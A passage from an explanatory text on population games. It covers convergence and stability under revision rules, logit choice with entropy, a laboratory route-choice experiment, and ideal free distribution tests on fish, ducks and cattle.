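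If all 100 agents start at C in the three-location example, they stay there with a payoff of −6, even though A is empty and would pay 20. If they start at A and C, they settle at (65, 0, 35) with a payoff of 0.5, although B would pay 14. These resting points are fragile, because any agents who try the better empty location will do well and others will copy them. Sandholm notes that no path that starts with some agents at every location can end at such a point. Escape is slow at first, because the number of new copiers is proportional to the number of agents already at the better location. If agents sometimes consider a location from the full list instead of copying, the mixed rule satisfies both conditions.

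### Convergence and stable states

When a rule satisfies both conditions and responds smoothly to changes in the distribution, the population in a potential game approaches equilibria from every starting point. It can't cycle, because the potential rises whenever the distribution changes. The three-location example has only one equilibrium, so every path leads to (40, 60, 0).

Suppose everyone starts at C, and each agent reconsiders at random times, once a day on average, and moves to the location with the highest payoff. At first, everyone who reconsiders chooses A, until A has 20 agents and its payoff has fallen to 14, the payoff at B. After that, 40 per cent of those who reconsider choose A and 60 per cent choose B, which keeps the two payoffs equal. The number at C falls by 63 per cent a day, and after five days fewer than one of the 100 agents is left there. These agents are in effect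 carrying out the Frank-Wolfe method in very small steps. The general theorems don't include a rate of convergence, which in this example depends on how often agents reconsider.

When there are several equilibria, the one the population reaches can depend on where it starts. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the population stays close to it after any small disturbance and eventually returns. Sandholm proves that, under the two conditions, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a local maximiser of the potential and has no other equilibria arbitrarily close to it. In the version of the example where C is a shopping street, the stable equilibria are (40, 60, 0) and (0, 0, 100). The third equilibrium, (32, 36, 32), is on the boundary between the starting points that lead to one and those that lead to the other.

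When prices are constant over some range, the equilibria can form a segment, such as all the splits between (40, 60) and (60, 40) in the earlier example with two locations. The segment is stable as a set, so after a disturbance the population returns to it, but possibly to a different split.

In games without a potential function, the outcome can depend on the rule agents use to change their choices. Sandholm compares five such rules in rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses. Under imitation, the population circles the even split forever in closed loops. It approaches the even split under the other four rules, which include Smith's rule and always choosing the best option. This game is contractive, and general results also establish convergence in contractive games under many rules.

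### Choosing with errors

The logit rule from the last section satisfies neither condition exactly, because agents keep making errors even at an equilibrium. The distribution stops changing when the loads, like the probabilities of choosing each location, are proportional to e^(Fᵢ/η). Taking logarithms, this means that

Fᵢ(x) − η ln xᵢ

is the same for every location. These are the first-order conditions for maximising

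f(x) − η(x₁ ln x₁ + … + xₙ ln xₙ).

The added term, including its minus sign, equals η times the entropy of the distribution, plus a constant. Entropy measures how evenly the agents are spread. Sandholm shows that the modified potential increases as a population follows the logit rule, so errors shift the prediction towards an even spread.

| Noise η | Loads at A, B, C | Payoffs at A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
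| Near 0 | 40, 60, 0 | 8, 8, 4 |
| 1 | 40.7, 58.5, 0.8 | 7.8, 8.2, 3.9 |
| 4 | 39.6, 49.7, 10.8 | 8.1, 9.0, 2.9 |
| Very large | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 10, 10.7, 0.7 |

With η = 4, errors put about ten agents at C who would otherwise be at B, and payoffs still differ between locations after the loads have settled. Experimental economists call these resting points quantal response equilibria. An observer who saw only the loads couldn't tell whether agents were making errors or whether some of them liked C more than the model assumed. The same formula also describes agents who make no errors but whose tastes vary at random in a particular way.

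Entropy is strictly concave, so if the potential is concave, there is exactly one logit distribution, even where prices are flat. With enough noise, some games with several equilibria also have only one logit distribution. In the game with two messaging systems whose payoffs are x₁ and x₂, the even split is unstable without noise, but it is the only rest point once the noise level η reaches ½.

### Two roads in a laboratory

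Testing these predictions takes many rounds of play because people need time to adjust, but early experiments were often short. In a market-entry game, each player either enters a market, where the payoff falls as more players enter, or stays out for a fixed payoff. *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) notes that researchers usually ran such games for only a small number of rounds. It also cites a game in which players had to coordinate on a common level of effort. Groups that played it for 100 rounds ended up at the best equilibrium, whereas groups in short experiments had ended up at the worst.

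Their own experiment is like a market-entry game with two markets and no option to stay out. In each of 12 sessions, 18 students at the University of Bonn each chose 200 times between a main road and a side road. With m students on the main road and s on the side road, the journey took 6 + 2m on the main road and 12 + 3s on the side road. Each student earned 40 minus the journey time. The students did not know these formulas, only that the main road was faster if both roads had the same number of users.

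With 12 students on the main road and 6 on the side road, the travel time is 30 on both. Switching would raise a student's time to 33 on the side road or 32 on the main road, so nobody gains by moving. In every other split, someone could shorten their journey by switching. The predicted number of students on each road is therefore unique, although there are 18,564 ways to choose the six who take the side road.

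In six sessions students learned only their own journey time after each round, and in the other six they learned the times on both roads. The average number of students on the side road was 5.98 in the first group and 6.06 in the second. Large logit errors would have pushed these averages towards 9, and there is no sign of that.

However, the number of students on each road kept varying from round to round until the sessions ended, with a standard deviation of between 1.5 and 1.9 on the side road. These fluctuations lower the average payoff from 10 to about 9.1 or 9.2, because more students get the low payoffs on a crowded road than the high payoffs on a quiet one. The fluctuations were only slightly smaller when students knew both journey times.

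Individual students also kept switching roads. On average, 4.8 of the 18 switched each round when they knew only their own travel time, and 4.3 when they knew the times on both roads. Selten and colleagues tested whether the students were randomising as in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where everyone takes the main road with probability 0.68. They rejected this because the equilibrium predicts 72 per cent more switches than the students made and only 5.7 students on the side road. Students who switched more often earned less.

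The students also followed different rules from one another. About 44 per cent tended to change roads after a bad payoff, as the simple rules above assume. Another 14 per cent tended to change after a good payoff, perhaps because they expected others to crowd onto the same road. The remaining 42 per cent showed no strong tendency either way. Selten and colleagues reproduced the averages, the fluctuations and the mix of habits in a simulation where all players started identical and became more likely to repeat whatever had paid well. They chose the four starting values to fit the data, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

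The experiment supports the predicted average loads, but the students kept switching routes. The theory allows this, since loads can stay constant while individuals trade places. If agents copy each other at random at (40, 60, 0), for example, as many move from A to B as from B to A. But the loads also kept fluctuating, which the theory doesn't predict. Part of the reason may be that there were only 18 students, so one switch changed a journey time by 2 or 3. In a larger population, independent switches would largely cancel out, but the fluctuations could persist if many drivers reacted to the same news.

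### Fish and ducks

The corresponding prediction for foraging animals is that the number at each feeding site is proportional to the food supplied there. Milinski tested this in 1979 by putting six sticklebacks in a tank and feeding them water fleas at both ends. When one end received twice as much food as the other, the average ratio of fish was 1.70, or about 3.8 fish to 2.2. When it received five times as much, the ratio was 4.36, or about 4.9 to 1.1. The fish took about four minutes to settle.

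*Competitive Foraging in Mallards* (Harper, 1982) describes a similar test with 33 ducks on a lake in Cambridge. Two people stood 20 metres apart and threw pieces of bread at a steady rate. When one threw twice as much as the other, the prediction was 11 ducks at the poorer site. After about 80 seconds, the average number there did not differ significantly from 11. Few ducks had eaten anything by then, so they can't have been comparing their own payoffs.

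To find out what the ducks were using instead, Harper had both people throw at the same rate but made the pieces at one site twice as heavy. The ducks first divided about equally and took more than six minutes to reach the predicted split. They seem to have initially judged the sites by how often bread landed, then corrected this using other information.

The number of ducks at each site matched the food, but the ducks didn't have equal payoffs. When all the bread went to a single site, six of the 33 ducks ate 59 per cent of it. Other ducks avoided these dominant birds. During one month, four of the six usually fed together, and the poorer site had an average of 9.3 ducks when they were there and 14.0 when they were at the richer site. Equilibrium requires that no duck could have done better by moving, and matching numbers don't prove this.

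### Why rich sites have too few animals

Kennedy (1992), in *The ideal free distribution*, reanalysed the published tests and found that the shortage of animals at richer sites was systematic, leaving animals spread more evenly than their food. Kennedy and Gray's 1993 critical review of the experiments started a heated debate, which Křivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008) recount in *The ideal free distribution*. Milinski replied to the review in 1994, and some later field studies supported the theory.

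One explanation is that animals can't tell exactly which site is better. Their errors would then spread them out, as logit errors do in the three-location example. Kennedy tested this explanation by changing the overall rate at which wild mallards were fed, and the results supported it. A simulation showed that even small limits on perception can cause large departures from the prediction. In another experiment, a relatively small increase in the travel time between sites made the departures larger. Kennedy thinks this happened because the distance made the sites harder to compare, not because of the burden of the journey.

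Earn and Johnstone (1997), in *A systematic error in tests of ideal free theory*, argue that part of the discrepancy comes from how researchers tested the prediction. The tests compared the average number of animals with the average amount of food, but the theory applies at each moment. Suppose the food at the rich site is 1 or 3, the food at the poor site is 0.5 or 1.5, and all four combinations are equally likely. The rich site then has twice as much food on average. If the animals match the food perfectly at every moment, the rich site has 67, 40, 86 or 67 per cent of them. The average is 65 per cent, a ratio of only 1.84 to 1.

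Earn and Johnstone applied this correction to 15 experiments, using an index that equals 1 when animals are distributed in proportion to the food and 0 when they divide evenly. The shortfall from 1 tended to be larger where the correction predicted a larger one, with a correlation of 0.68. Earn and Johnstone conclude that the correction often explains most of the discrepancy, but by their own figures it explains more than half in only six of the experiments. The index averages 0.77 in the data and 0.90 in the corrected prediction, so the correction accounts for a little under half of the total shortfall.

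The correction also relies on the assumption that the number of animals at a site varies only because the food supply does. Food is hard to measure while animals are eating it, so its variation was inferred from the variation in the number of animals. If the animals were partly wandering at random, their numbers would vary even with a constant food supply, and the correction would be too large. Jackson, Humphries and Ruxton (2004), in *Resolving the departures of observed results from the Ideal Free Distribution*, attribute the departures to this kind of random movement.

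Random movement also matters when some animals compete better than others. Suppose there are three strong fish and six weak ones, each strong fish eats as much as two weak ones, and one of two sites has twice as much food as the other. In equilibrium, the richer site must have two thirds of the total eating capacity, and three different combinations of strong and weak fish satisfy this.

| Strong and weak fish at the richer site | Fish at each site | Ways to choose the fish |
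|---|---|---|
| 3 strong, 2 weak | 5 and 4 | 15 |
| 2 strong, 4 weak | 6 and 3 | 45 |
| 1 strong, 6 weak | 7 and 2 | 3 |

If the fish keep moving and every way is equally likely, the most common result is 6 and 3, which looks like perfect matching by equal competitors, but the average at the richer site is 5.8. *Movement between patches, unequal competitors and the ideal free distribution* uses a fuller model to argue, similarly, that researchers who thought they had seen equal competitors matching their food had really seen unequal ones, with slightly too few at the better site.

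Sometimes the payoffs in the model are wrong. *Exploring dairy heifers' consistency in social motivation* reports a test in which groups of three young cows could feed on a richer or a poorer side. The predicted distribution was two on the richer side and one on the poorer, but the groups fed that way only 25 per cent of the time. While all three were feeding, they were on the same side more than half the time, compared with a quarter if each had chosen by tossing a coin. Cattle like company, so a location becomes more attractive to them as others arrive. A model in which payoffs only fall with crowding leaves this out.

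Vehrencamp, Clifton and Bradbury (2015), in *The ideal free antelope*, observe that behavioural ecologists usually test the outcome, the share of animals at each site, while population ecologists study the process, including whether how animals spread out depends on density. The shares can be the same whether animals have stopped moving or keep trading places, and only records of individual animals can distinguish these cases. The heifers, for instance, switched sides about 19 times each on average.
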